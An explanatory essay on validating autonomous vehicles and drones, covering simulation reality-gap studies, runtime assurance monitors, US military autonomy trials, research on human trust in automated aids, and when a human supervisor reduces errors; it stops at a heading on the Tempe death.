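Research on automated driving often checks only part of the gap between simulation and reality. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of this "reality gap", chosen from 4,195 publications. Of the 235, 94% reported some validation or measurement, but only 61, about a quarter, used measures from more than one of four families: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A simulator may produce convincing camera images and still lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the car is safe. Making the images more realistic may also leave every test result unchanged, in which case it has not made the tests more trustworthy.

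### The same drives in simulation and in a real room

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured which parts of a simulation cause the gap. They used a small car with a camera and a depth sensor that reaches five metres, and built a simulated copy of the car and its tracks. They ran hundreds of tests, each in one of four ways:

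- In full simulation, both the car and its surroundings were simulated.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved across the real floor, but its driving software received simulated images.
- In mixed reality, the software received real images with simulated obstacles added.
- In real-world tests, the car, images and obstacles were all real.

Four motion-capture cameras tracked the car 100 times a second, so the simulator could keep its copy of the car in the same position. In mixed reality, the software compared the depth sensor's real and simulated readings at every pixel and kept the shorter distance, so a simulated box could hide a real wall behind it.

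The researchers tested an end-to-end driving system and a modular one. Both had to stay in their lane and avoid two obstacles. In the easiest of three scenarios, the obstacles stood on straight stretches shortly after a turn. In a harder scenario, one obstacle stood on the turn and the other just after it. The third took place in a different room, with a cluttered background and lane markings 3 centimetres wide instead of 10.

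Full simulation underestimated how much the real car's behaviour varied, because its model of the car's motion was too ideal. Using the real car made the motion more realistic, but the software still received simulated images. Differences in what the car perceived affected its behaviour more than differences in how it moved. Mixed reality came closest to the real tests on every measure and was the only one of the three substitutes to reproduce the real failures. If the same holds for the medicine drone, the hospital would gain more from real camera images than from a more detailed model of the propellers.

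However, the car was small and drove indoors. Motion may matter more for a full-size car braking on a wet road. The modular system also got its position from the motion-capture cameras, so the experiment did not include the position errors that took the underwater vehicle into no-go areas. In all four kinds of test, a workstation ran the driving software, so the results do not reflect any delay from a slower onboard computer.

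### Runtime assurance

Even a well-checked simulator misses some failures, so a live trial may put a faulty controller in charge of a machine that can hurt people. Runtime assurance reduces this risk by adding a simple, verified monitor that takes over when the complex controller is about to exceed safe limits. The Department of Defense calls runtime assurance a "wrapper" around the autonomy. With the monitor in place, testers can try riskier manoeuvres and recover the vehicle quickly for the next run. It can also stay on board when the vehicle enters service.

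Suppose the drone is flying straight towards the crane.

1. The **monitor** reads the drone's speed and its distance from the crane ten times a second.
2. The **switching rule** compares that distance with the shortest one from which the drone can still stop safely.
3. If the drone is too close, the **backup controller** takes over, brakes, holds the drone in a hover and alerts the operator.

The shortest safe distance is

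d = v × t + v² ÷ (2a) + e + m

where v is the speed, t the time it takes to detect the problem and switch, a the braking rate, e the largest error in the measured distance and m the gap that should remain at the end. At 12 metres per second, with a switching time of 0.25 seconds, braking of 4 metres per second squared, an error of up to 2 metres and a gap of 3 metres, d is 3 + 18 + 2 + 3 = 26 metres.

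Under this rule, the monitor switches too late if the braking is weaker than the engineers assumed. If a tailwind reduces braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs 24 metres to stop instead of 18. If the monitor switches at exactly 26 metres, the drone travels 3 metres before it starts to brake. It then has 23 metres left and hits the crane at about 2.4 metres per second. If the monitor has also overestimated the distance by 2 metres, the impact speed is about 4.2 metres per second.

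The engineers could allow for the tailwind by raising the limit to 32 metres, but then the monitor would often switch too early. Suppose the main controller always turns away in time, at an average distance of 30 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres. A 26-metre limit interrupts about 9% of these safe flights, and a 32-metre limit interrupts about 75%. Each interruption uses battery and delays the medicine. During a test, it also prevents the engineers from seeing what the main controller would have done.

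Slowing the drone near the crane works better than either limit. At 8 metres per second, the safe distance is only 17.7 metres even with the tailwind, so a controller that still turns away at around 30 metres would almost never trigger the monitor. The engineers also need a rule for when to return control to the main controller. If it takes over as soon as the drone is outside the limit, the drone may fly straight back, and the two controllers could alternate until the battery runs low.

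A distance rule covers only one hazard. It can't prevent the drone from taking the medicine to the wrong village. The Department of Defense considers it a significant challenge to define safe limits over many conditions at once and check them in real time. The monitor may also share a weakness with the controller it supervises. If both depend on the same camera, fog can make both fail. The backup controller also needs a safe action to take. A small drone can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving forward, so it needs a clear area to circle in.

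The department would accept weaker evidence about the main controller once a validated monitor is on board. This is reasonable if the monitor catches the dangerous failures, but it makes a fault in the monitor more serious. Testers should therefore report how often the monitor intervened as well as how many flights ended safely. If 100 flights ended without a crash but the monitor intervened in nine, the main controller still needs work.

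### A combat aircraft turns the wrong way

A person did the monitor's job during a test of a collaborative combat aircraft, one of the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is developing to accompany crewed fighters. The flight, which the test pilot describes in War on the Rocks, was the first live flight of one of these aircraft under their shared autonomy software. The aircraft had to hold an altitude and airspeed within a defined area and decide on its own which way to turn to stay inside.

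When the autonomous system made an inappropriate turn, the pilot commanded a heading the team had planned beforehand. This reduced the chance of another unexpected turn, which might have caused a mid-air collision. The planned heading served as the backup controller, and the pilot's judgement served as the rule for switching to it. An expert was also on call throughout.

Almost nothing varied during the flight because the aircraft had one task under controlled conditions. The task would have been easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot, but the team could clearly tell good performance from bad, so they learned something from the wrong turn. The pilot, who has since proposed a manual for supervising such aircraft, warns that combat will not offer the same controlled conditions.

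### Fort Knox

On 15 October 2026, DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, sent four driverless vehicles to look for simulated enemies at Fort Knox in Kentucky. This was the first complete test of the system, from satellite image to action on the ground, according to OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish news report based on the US Army's account. The team had previously tested individual parts and connections at company sites.

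An operator received a simulated warning and assigned the mission. One vehicle went ahead, detected a possible target halfway up a hill and stopped to wait for orders. Two others moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away. The vehicles moved by themselves and detected and tracked targets without help. The operator received a cropped image of each detection and had to approve any attack.

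The trial tested whether the parts would work together, but the published accounts describe only one sequence of events with one simulated threat. With 95% confidence, one success in one attempt shows only that the success rate is above 5%. Showing a rate above 90% would take 29 successes in a row. The organisers could also have mixed the target with farm vehicles and decoys to find out how often the operator would receive a misleading image.

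Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that the testers consider the vehicles ready for other missions, such as carrying food and ammunition. The testers presumably base that judgement more on the programme's five years of work than on this one run. Another trial, with serving soldiers, is due in December.

### Project Sandhills 2.0

Project Sandhills 2.0, at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, is an Army effort to clear minefields and other obstacles with fewer soldiers near them. It uses driverless pickup trucks, drones that look for mines and a defence against enemy drones. *20th Engineer Brigade Sandhills Project* (Hernandez, 2026) describes an event on 10 June 2026 that focused on securing the data links between machines and soldiers. A live-fire exercise followed on 18 August.

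Military Times reports that soldiers still planned the drones' routes and operated them, and that a person had to authorise the anti-drone weapon. The weapon is a shotgun turret on the roof of a truck, which Defense Daily's *Army Begins Assessing Counter-Drone Technology To Aid Countermine Efforts* describes as semi-autonomous. It detects an approaching drone by sound, tracks it by camera and can hit it at distances from 100 down to 10 metres. A drone flying at 30 metres per second crosses that range in three seconds. If a person has to approve each shot separately, they have very little time to look at the target and decide.

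The range comes from a description of the turret, not from a published test result. In its report on the August exercise, Tom's Hardware asks for the missing figures, including the share of drones destroyed with one shot and how many the turret can handle per minute. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the turret protects a truck from one drone or from ten. Biesecker reports in *Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan* that the Army planned more assessments before a larger exercise in California in the autumn.

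### Trials that a machine can fail

The Department of Defense separates experiments from tests that check a requirement. An experiment explores what a system might do, and its success criteria can change. Sandhills fits this description because the soldiers' comments help decide what the Army develops next. Fort Knox was closer to a demonstration, with about two dozen visitors watching a planned mission. Both can reveal problems, but a requirement test needs failure criteria that are set beforehand.

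For Fort Knox, the testers might require the vehicles to find at least 90% of the targets and send the operator no more than one false detection per mission. They would then run enough missions to measure both. People outside the development team would choose the target positions, and the testers would publish the result even if the vehicles failed.

An opponent can also make failure possible. In November 2025, soldiers used vehicles from the same DARPA programme as the enemy side in a live exercise in California, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing*. The soldiers facing these vehicles could try things that the organisers of a demonstration would have avoided.

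The Army held a competition for companies in Germany in March 2026. *2CR Tests Cutting Edge Robotic Tech During xTech|Edge* (Saldivar, 2026) describes soldiers driving the companies' ground vehicles through infantry courses on rough terrain to find their limits. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army tests robotic casualty evacuation in Lithuania exercise* reports that there were five winners. The winners did better than their rivals, but all the entrants might still have been too unreliable for combat.

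The Army has also opened some of its test ranges to companies without a government contract. The U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* describes a process of flying, failing, fixing and flying again, and announces an event in September 2026 that would imitate the electronic warfare in Ukraine. A company whose drone had flown only with a clear radio signal could use such an event to find out what the drone does when it loses the signal.

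## What operators expect of a machine and how they react when it errs

An operator who must approve every attack, as at Fort Knox, can approve a false detection, but can also reject a real one because the software was wrong earlier in the day. The *perfect automation schema*, a theory about why people reject sound advice from machines, holds that people expect automation to work almost without error, or consider it useless once it errs.

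Suppose an operator on the survey ship uses software that labels sonar images as mines or harmless objects, and she expects it to be right nearly every time. If it labels an obvious lobster pot as a mine, the theory predicts that her trust will fall much further than one mistake warrants, and further than it would if a colleague had made the same mistake. She will then ignore the labels, although the software still makes fewer mistakes than she does. Researchers call this *disuse*, which means relying too little on automation that would help. Relying on it too much is *misuse*.

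### Looking for a camouflaged soldier

The theory came out of experiments with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the task. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post, for three quarters of a second each. About half the photographs contained a soldier in camouflage, and the students had to say whether they had seen one. A program called a contrast detector also reported whether the soldier was "present" or "absent".

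In one set of experiments, the students saw the detector's verdict only after they had answered. At the end, the researchers told some of them how many errors they and the detector had made. The researchers then offered 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials, and each student chose whether her own answers or the detector's would count. Even among students who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment, 67% of students ignored an automated aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

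This choice may have cost them little. A student who was wrong on 40 of 200 photographs could expect to earn $4.00 from her own answers and $4.50 from the answers of a detector that was wrong on 20. Some students may have given up 50 cents because they preferred to rely on their own work, regardless of what they thought of machines. In their written explanations, 23% said that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

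The result changed when students saw the verdict before answering. They answered wrongly 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, so Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that misuse (accepting wrong advice) was more likely than disuse (rejecting correct advice). But a good detector gives people far more chances for disuse than for misuse. If the same rates applied to a detector that was right on 180 of 200 photographs, a student would follow about 5 wrong verdicts and overrule about 23 correct ones.

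To test whether people treat machines differently from other people, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection*, compared human and automated advisers in three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students tended to rely on themselves whichever adviser they had. When asked, they favoured automated aids over human ones, but during the task they were more likely to disuse the automated aids. A perfect automation schema could explain this contradiction, but at that point researchers had only inferred the schema from behaviour and had no way to measure it.

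Three more studies tracked trust over time. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) found that students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. An explanation led students to trust and use the aid more, even when it did not deserve the trust.

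### High expectations and all-or-none thinking

The perfect automation schema combines two beliefs, high expectations of a machine and all-or-none thinking about its errors. A person can hold the first without the second, expecting a machine to do very well but tolerating an occasional error. Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, wrote a questionnaire that scores the two beliefs separately. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, later used the same ten items and quote one of each kind: "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions" measures high expectations, and "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken" measures all-or-none thinking. People rate their agreement from one to five.

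In two studies, Huber and colleagues had participants complete the questionnaire, work with imperfect automated aids and report their trust. Scores for high expectations and all-or-none thinking were only weakly related. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aid made errors, while high expectations did not predict the loss. The researchers suggest that all-or-none thinking may be the better measure of the schema.

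Probability shows how two operators with the same expectations could react so differently to one error. Suppose both expect the sonar software to be right 97% of the time. One bases this on something like 100 earlier images, of which the software got 97 right. If it gets the next image wrong, her estimate falls to 97/101, or 96%.

The other operator thinks in terms of working and broken machines. She gives a 95% chance that the software works, in which case it errs once in 1,000 images, and a 5% chance that it is broken, in which case it is wrong half the time. This also comes to an expected accuracy of about 97%. But a broken machine is far more likely to produce an error, so after seeing one she calculates

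P(broken | error) = (0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.96

and her expected accuracy drops to about 52%. Her reasoning is sound, given what she believes about machines. It also suggests why an explanation protected trust in the 2003 studies, since an operator who knows that lobster pots confuse the software has a reason for the error other than a broken machine.

Three later studies appear to contradict the questionnaire results. In two of them, people worked with a robot in a simulator. The third asked F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In all three, people with high expectations trusted the machine more, and all-or-none thinking was unrelated to trust.

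The two sets of results could be compatible if high expectations determine how much people trust a machine to begin with, and all-or-none thinking determines how far that trust falls after an error. The pilots were describing their trust in a system already in service, so we cannot tell from their answers how that trust would change if the system pulled an aircraft up for no reason during a low pass.

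Poor measurement may also explain why no link with all-or-none thinking appeared. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues point out that the questionnaire has shown poor internal consistency, meaning that items meant to measure the same belief do not agree well. Inconsistent scores weaken the observed correlation. If the true correlation between a belief and trust is 0.30, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, researchers would observe only 0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.20, which a small study could easily miss.

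Gibson and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire with better consistency, but it predicted about as well as the old one how trustworthy people found a system, how much they intended to rely on it and how willing they were to endorse its use. So noise in the old questionnaire is probably not the whole explanation.

### Comparing machines with human experts

The theory also predicts that people forgive a human adviser more readily than a machine. Newer experiments tested this with 823 participants and three tasks: deciding on loans, estimating the number of malignant cells in simulated X-ray scans, and judging how reactive the containers in a simulated chemical plant were. The researchers told each participant that recommendations came from a human expert, an AI or a conventional decision support system. Half the participants received only correct recommendations. The other half received one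 obviously wrong recommendation, which reduced the adviser's accuracy to 90%.

| Task | Average trust in the human expert | In the AI | In the conventional system | Variation in trust due to the type of adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decisions | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 | 5% |
| X-ray scans | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 | 12% |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 6% |

In every task, participants trusted the human expert most. The type of adviser had a modest effect, as the last column shows, because trust also varied widely among people given the same adviser. In the X-ray and chemical plant tasks, a wrong recommendation reduced trust in the adviser. In the loan task, average trust fell from 81.5 to 77.7, just short of statistical significance. By comparison, calling the adviser an AI instead of a human expert lowered trust by about 17 points in the X-ray task.

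The researchers found no sign that participants forgave the human adviser more readily than the machine. Participants underrated all the advisers, on average putting their reliability at 75% to 85% when it was really 90% or 100%. Since people seemed to expect less of machines than of humans, and not to punish machines' errors more, the researchers proposed an *imperfect* automation schema.

Participants did not dislike machines in general. When asked who should assess their own loan application, they preferred either kind of software to the human, perhaps because they thought software would be less biased.

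The experiments are stronger evidence about how much people trust machines than about how readily they forgive them. The loan task had about 47 people in each combination of adviser and outcome, and individual ratings varied by roughly 16 points around the average. The difference between two advisers in how far trust fell would therefore be uncertain by about 9 points either way, more than twice the average fall of 3.8 points. A machine could have lost considerably more trust than a human without the difference showing up in the results.

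How the human adviser is described may explain part of the conflict with the older results. The human advisers in earlier studies were not experts, and a student may well prefer a contrast detector to another student. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, tested this online with simulated medical X-rays, presenting the adviser as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Every participant received perfect advice at first, then advice with failures, then perfect advice again. Participants trusted the expert most, then the AI, and the novice least.

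Rieger and colleagues again found that trust fell when the advice became unreliable and recovered when it improved, and that people forgave all three advisers about equally. Differences in expertise can therefore explain why people trust some advisers more at the start, but not why machines lost more trust after errors in the older studies.

At least one newer set of studies did find a heavier penalty for machines. Alarcon (2021), in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, a final report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, compared human and robot partners who failed in ability (doing the job badly), integrity (breaking shared principles) or benevolence (not having the other person's interests at heart). Robots lost more trust than humans did, with much stronger effects for failures of ability than for the other two kinds. Failures of ability are the most relevant to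 military operators, because they include errors such as a sonar program mislabeling a mine.

Alarcon also found that scores on the perfect automation schema helped predict how people's view of a partner's benevolence changed after a failure. This is odd, since the schema is a belief about performance.

Danger and workload may also affect trust. Pearson (2016) asked 126 people to choose the safest route for a military convoy when a human and an automated tool recommended different ones. People trusted the human more as perceived risk rose, and the automation less as their workload rose. If soldiers react the same way, they will trust a tool least when they are too busy to do the task themselves.

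### How trust follows changing reliability

Most of these experiments kept the machine's reliability fixed or changed it once or twice. In use, an aid may get worse when conditions change or better when engineers retrain it. Two online experiments examined how trust changes in such cases. Participants saw a pattern of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and had to say which colour covered more of it, which was hard because the split was always 51 to 49. Before each pattern, an automated aid recommended an answer. Participants rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100 every ten trials, and nobody told them whether they or the aid had been right.

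In the first experiment, 98 people completed 300 trials in six blocks of 50. For 45 of them, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% in steps of ten points. Their trust rose a little while the aid was perfect, then declined after a delay. For the other 53, the aid improved from 50% to 100%. Their trust fell steadily, even though they gave more correct answers as the aid got better.

The researchers suspected that people had permanently lost trust in the earlier aid because it began by guessing, so they ran another experiment in which 49 people started with an aid that was right 70% of the time. The aid reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. This time, trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. If an aid will improve in use, the researchers recommend that developers wait until it is about 70% reliable before releasing it. They recruited the groups for the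 two experiments separately, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised one.

Even the people whose trust had grown did not make full use of the aid. Their accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% in every block, including the three in which the aid was perfect. Each trial had only two possible answers, so every mistake in those three blocks meant going against a correct recommendation, which people did in about eight to ten of every 50 trials.

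The lack of feedback may explain why people underrate a good aid. They can only compare its recommendations with their own impressions, which are often wrong. If a person is right with probability h and the aid with probability r, and their errors are independent, they disagree with probability

r(1 − h) + (1 − r)h

To a person who is right 80% of the time, even a perfect aid appears wrong in 20% of trials, and an aid that is right 70% of the time appears wrong in 38%. These disagreements should have become rarer as the aid improved, so trust probably kept falling because of first impressions.

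Operators should do better when they see the results of their decisions and when they know their own job well. In both experiments, trust followed the aid's reliability more closely when people were confident in their own judgement.

Expectations also affect how people track changes in a machine's reliability. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated aid. The aid's reliability fell from 100% to 80%, rose from 60% to 80% or stayed at 80%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) review this research in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* and report that people with high expectations of automation responded more to the changes. High expectations therefore seem to make people more attentive to how reliable a machine is, which is useful in an operator.

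Zhang and colleagues also describe an experiment in a simulated warehouse, in which an aid was always 75% reliable but the researchers told different groups that it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. The groups that heard 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability. The group that heard 90% gave the most accurate estimates, so the exaggerated figure offset people's tendency to underrate the aid.

People's stated trust in a machine is a poor guide to how they use it. In a classic experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues recount, participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days and could control each part manually or automatically. Their trust dropped after a fault and soon recovered, but they rarely switched between manual and automatic control during a session, even after a failure. To learn whether the sonar operator will keep using the software after the lobster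 pot incident, a tester should watch how she handles the next hundred labels as well as ask her how she feels about the software.

### When an aid is worse than none

Operators are sometimes right to ignore an aid. Zhang and colleagues cite a widely used rule from a 2007 literature review by Wickens and Dixon, that an aid less than about 70% to 75% reliable may leave people worse off than no aid at all.

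Their own experiment fits this rule. Students decided as fast as they could whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, with one that was right 50% of the time, or alone. In the results from 32 students, correct answers took longer with the 50% aid than alone. The 82% aid did not make the students significantly faster or slower. With only two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so it can only distract. The experiment tested no aid between 50% and 82%, so it does not show where the threshold lies.

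A fixed threshold is also doubtful in principle, because the value of an aid depends on how good the operator is and when she relies on it. Suppose the sonar operator is sure about half of the images and gets 95% of those right. She is unsure about the other half and gets 65% of them right, so her overall accuracy is 80%. She then gets software that is right 75% of the time on both hard and easy images.

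- If she always follows the software, her accuracy drops to 75%.
- If she follows it only when she is unsure, her accuracy rises to (0.5 × 0.95) + (0.5 × 0.75) = 85%.
- If the software is right only 60% of the time and she follows it when unsure, her accuracy is 77.5%, lower than without it.

An operator who follows the software only when unsure benefits if it is more than 65% accurate, which is her own accuracy on the images she finds hard. An operator who always follows it benefits only if it is more than 80% accurate. An expert needs more accurate software than a beginner does, and software that fails on the same half-buried mines as the operator will help less than its average accuracy suggests.

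A single reliability figure can also hide the kind of error the operator sees. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sonar images show a mine, and the software finds nine of them but gives a false alarm on 5% of the other 990. It is right on about 95% of the images, well above the supposed threshold, but about 50 of the operator's 59 alarms are false. Dzindolet and colleagues mention the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore an alarm that has been wrong before. Some evidence suggests that false alarms damage performance more than missed targets do, because people also start to doubt the machine when it is silent. An operator who stops responding to these alarms would look like someone with a perfect automation schema, but she may only be reacting to the fact that about five in six are false.

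People don't necessarily use an aid well, even when it is highly reliable. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 93% reliable and compared their results with seven statistical models of how a person's judgement and an aid's might be combined. They designed the comparison to explain why people with an aid often do worse than they would if they combined the two judgements ideally.

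### How much of the theory survives

The broad claim that operators expect perfection from machines is hard to defend. Participants in the newer experiments trusted an AI less than a human expert even when its advice had been faultless, and they underrated accurate advice from either. The narrower claim about all-or-none thinking has better support. People who believe that a machine either works or is broken seem to lose more trust when it errs. It is still unclear whether people punish machines more than humans for the same error. The Cameron University and Air Force studies found that they do, while the newer comparisons with experts found no difference but could have missed a moderate one.

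Operators can reject a useful machine even if they never expected it to be perfect. They may trust what they see over what the machine reports, mistake their own errors for the machine's, or have first used it when it still performed poorly. Lowering their expectations alone would not address any of these causes, and could make operators underrate the machine even more.

Most of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers who made hundreds of quick decisions with little at stake. In the X-ray experiment by Rieger and colleagues, "AI" was also only a description given to participants, so the experiment isolates the effect of the name but does not show how people respond to a current AI system. A system that explains its answers fluently, or argues when an operator disagrees, could regain trust after an error in ways that a red or green circle on a photograph of Fort Sill could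 not.

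## What a human supervisor adds and where supervision fails

A human operator makes an autonomous system safer only if she corrects enough errors to make up for the ones she introduces. An operator who doubts a good machine will sometimes stop it when it is right, and one who has stopped watching will miss its mistakes.

### What a person can contribute

A person may know things that the machine cannot sense. Suppose the medicine drone is about to land on the field beside the village clinic. Its camera shows an empty field, but the nurse has just told the operator that a football match starts there in five minutes. The operator can send the drone to another landing site, even though its programmers did not anticipate a football match.

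People also tend to make different mistakes from machines. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on classifying pictures of birds. People working alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but people who could see the AI's predictions were right 90% of the time. The predictions could not have helped if the AI had been wrong on every picture that people got wrong. If their errors were independent, people and the AI would both be wrong on only about 5% of the pictures (0.19 × 0.27).

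The operator, unlike the drone, can also answer for the outcome. If the drone injures someone, investigators can ask her what she saw and why she let the flight continue, and her employer or a court can hold her responsible.

### When a supervisor reduces errors

Let e be the share of the machine's actions that are wrong. The supervisor corrects a share c of these errors and wrongly overrides a share f of the correct actions. The error rate of the two together is

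e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

where e(1 − c) represents the machine's errors that she misses and (1 − e)f the errors that she adds.

Suppose the drone makes the wrong choice in 2% of its landings, and the operator catches 80% of those errors but overrides 3% of the correct choices. In 1,000 landings, the drone alone would make 20 errors. The operator would correct 16 of them but also override about 29 of the 980 correct choices. Together they would make about 33 errors, so the drone would do better alone.

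The operator lowers the error rate only if she corrects more errors than she adds, which means

f < ec ÷ (1 − e)

In this example, f has to be below 0.016 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.6%. The limit gets stricter as the machine improves or as the supervisor catches fewer errors.

| Machine's error rate | Limit on f if she catches 80% of errors | Limit on f if she catches 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
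| 2% | 1.6% | 0.67% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.03% |

If a machine errs once in 1,000 actions, a supervisor who catches 80% of the errors will still cause more errors than they prevent if they wrongly override more than about one in 1,250 correct actions. An operator who sees one error and decides that the machine is broken, as the perfect automation schema predicts, will quickly exceed that limit.

The formula counts every error equally, but a needless diversion may only delay the medicine, while a bad landing may kill someone. The operator in the example prevents 16 bad landings but causes about 29 needless diversions, so she is worth having if a bad landing does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a needless diversion, which it surely does. The calculation is harder for an air defence crew because both kinds of error can kill. The crew may destroy a friendly aircraft by firing or let a missile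 through by holding fire.

### Why supervisors miss errors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervisors often perform badly. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including the emergencies. An operator who no longer does the routine work gets out of practice, so she is least prepared when she has to take over. She therefore needs more training than before. She also has the exhausting job of watching for problems that rarely happen.

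People who have been watching a machine do a task are worse at taking it over than people who have been doing it themselves. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. One reason is a loss of *situation awareness*, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. An operator who has flown a drone by hand for ten minutes knows that the wind keeps pushing it left. If an operator who has been answering emails during that time needs eight seconds to work this out, a drone flying at 12 metres per second will travel 96 metres before she can respond sensibly.

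Complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, using a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any engine fault the system missed. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught about 33% of those faults, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about 82%. When watching the gauges was their only job, participants had little trouble catching them.

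For a machine that errs 2% of the time, a fall in c from 82% to 33% lowers the limit on f from 1.7% to 0.67%. Supervisors in the field may do even worse than the participants, because the simulated system failed many times in a session, while a safety driver may wait months for a dangerous failure.

Not every drop in checking is complacency. Suppose each check costs the operator k in lost time, faults arise at rate λ, and a fault does harm h for every minute that it goes unnoticed. If she checks every T minutes, a fault lasts T/2 minutes on average before she finds it. The total cost per minute is

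k/T + λhT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2k ÷ λh). If faults become a hundred times rarer, a sensible operator will wait ten times as long between checks. This works for a slow leak in a fuel tank. It does not work for a car, where a fault can kill someone in a few seconds, so that only continuous attention will do.

Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. It can make people act wrongly as well as fail to act. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, gave pilots in a flight simulator a false automated warning of an engine fire. All of them shut the engine down, though in interviews they had said that such a warning alone would not justify a shutdown and that they would only reduce the engine's power to idle.

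How well a supervisor handles a failure also depends on how much of the task is automated. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved people's performance and reduced their workload while the machine worked properly, but it worsened their performance and situation awareness when the machine failed. These losses were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. These results suggest that sonar software that highlights a suspicious echo leaves the operator better prepared for its failures than software that recommends where to send the explosive charge.

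*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Ruff and colleagues that seems to favour a little more automation. Operators of several drones benefited most when the software proposed an action and needed their consent to carry it out. Manual control probably did not reduce their workload, and full automation did not keep them involved enough. Software that proposes an action has already selected it, which is beyond the point where Onnasch and colleagues found losses. Both results could hold if requiring consent improves performance overall but leaves people less ready for a failure.

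### Experiments on people working with AI

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to test whether combining people and AI generally improves performance. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

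| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |

AI helped people on average, but the person or the AI, whichever was stronger, would usually have done better alone. The gain from combining them on creative tasks could be due to chance, though the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant.

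The bird experiment is one of the cases where people were better than the AI and gained from using it. The same researchers also asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, using the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. People alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69% of the time, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

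The AI's error rate, e, was 27% in both tasks. With people involved, the error rate fell to 10% on the bird task, so by the error formula they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, since 0.27 × (1 − 0.63) = 0.10. On the hotel reviews, the error rate rose to 31%. To add those four points, participants must have overruled at least 5.5% of the AI's correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

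Researchers have put a lot of effort into showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. They see more promise in dividing the work so that the AI does only the parts at which it is clearly better. Only three of the experiments had fixed such a division in advance. The average gain in those three, 0.22, is encouraging, but the uncertainty ranges from −0.42 to 0.87.

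A supervisor who approves or rejects a machine's actions is choosing between set options. If the machine is also better at the task than she is, these are the conditions under which the experiments found losses. This probably applies to more tasks in 2026 than it did when the experiments ended in June 2023, because AI systems have improved a great deal since then and people have not.

The average should not settle the matter for military or road vehicles. An accuracy score counts a needless diversion and a fatal crash as one error each. The results also varied widely between experiments, and the tasks researchers chose may differ from practical uses of AI. Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, and a partner may be most useful on those tasks.

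### The death in Tempe

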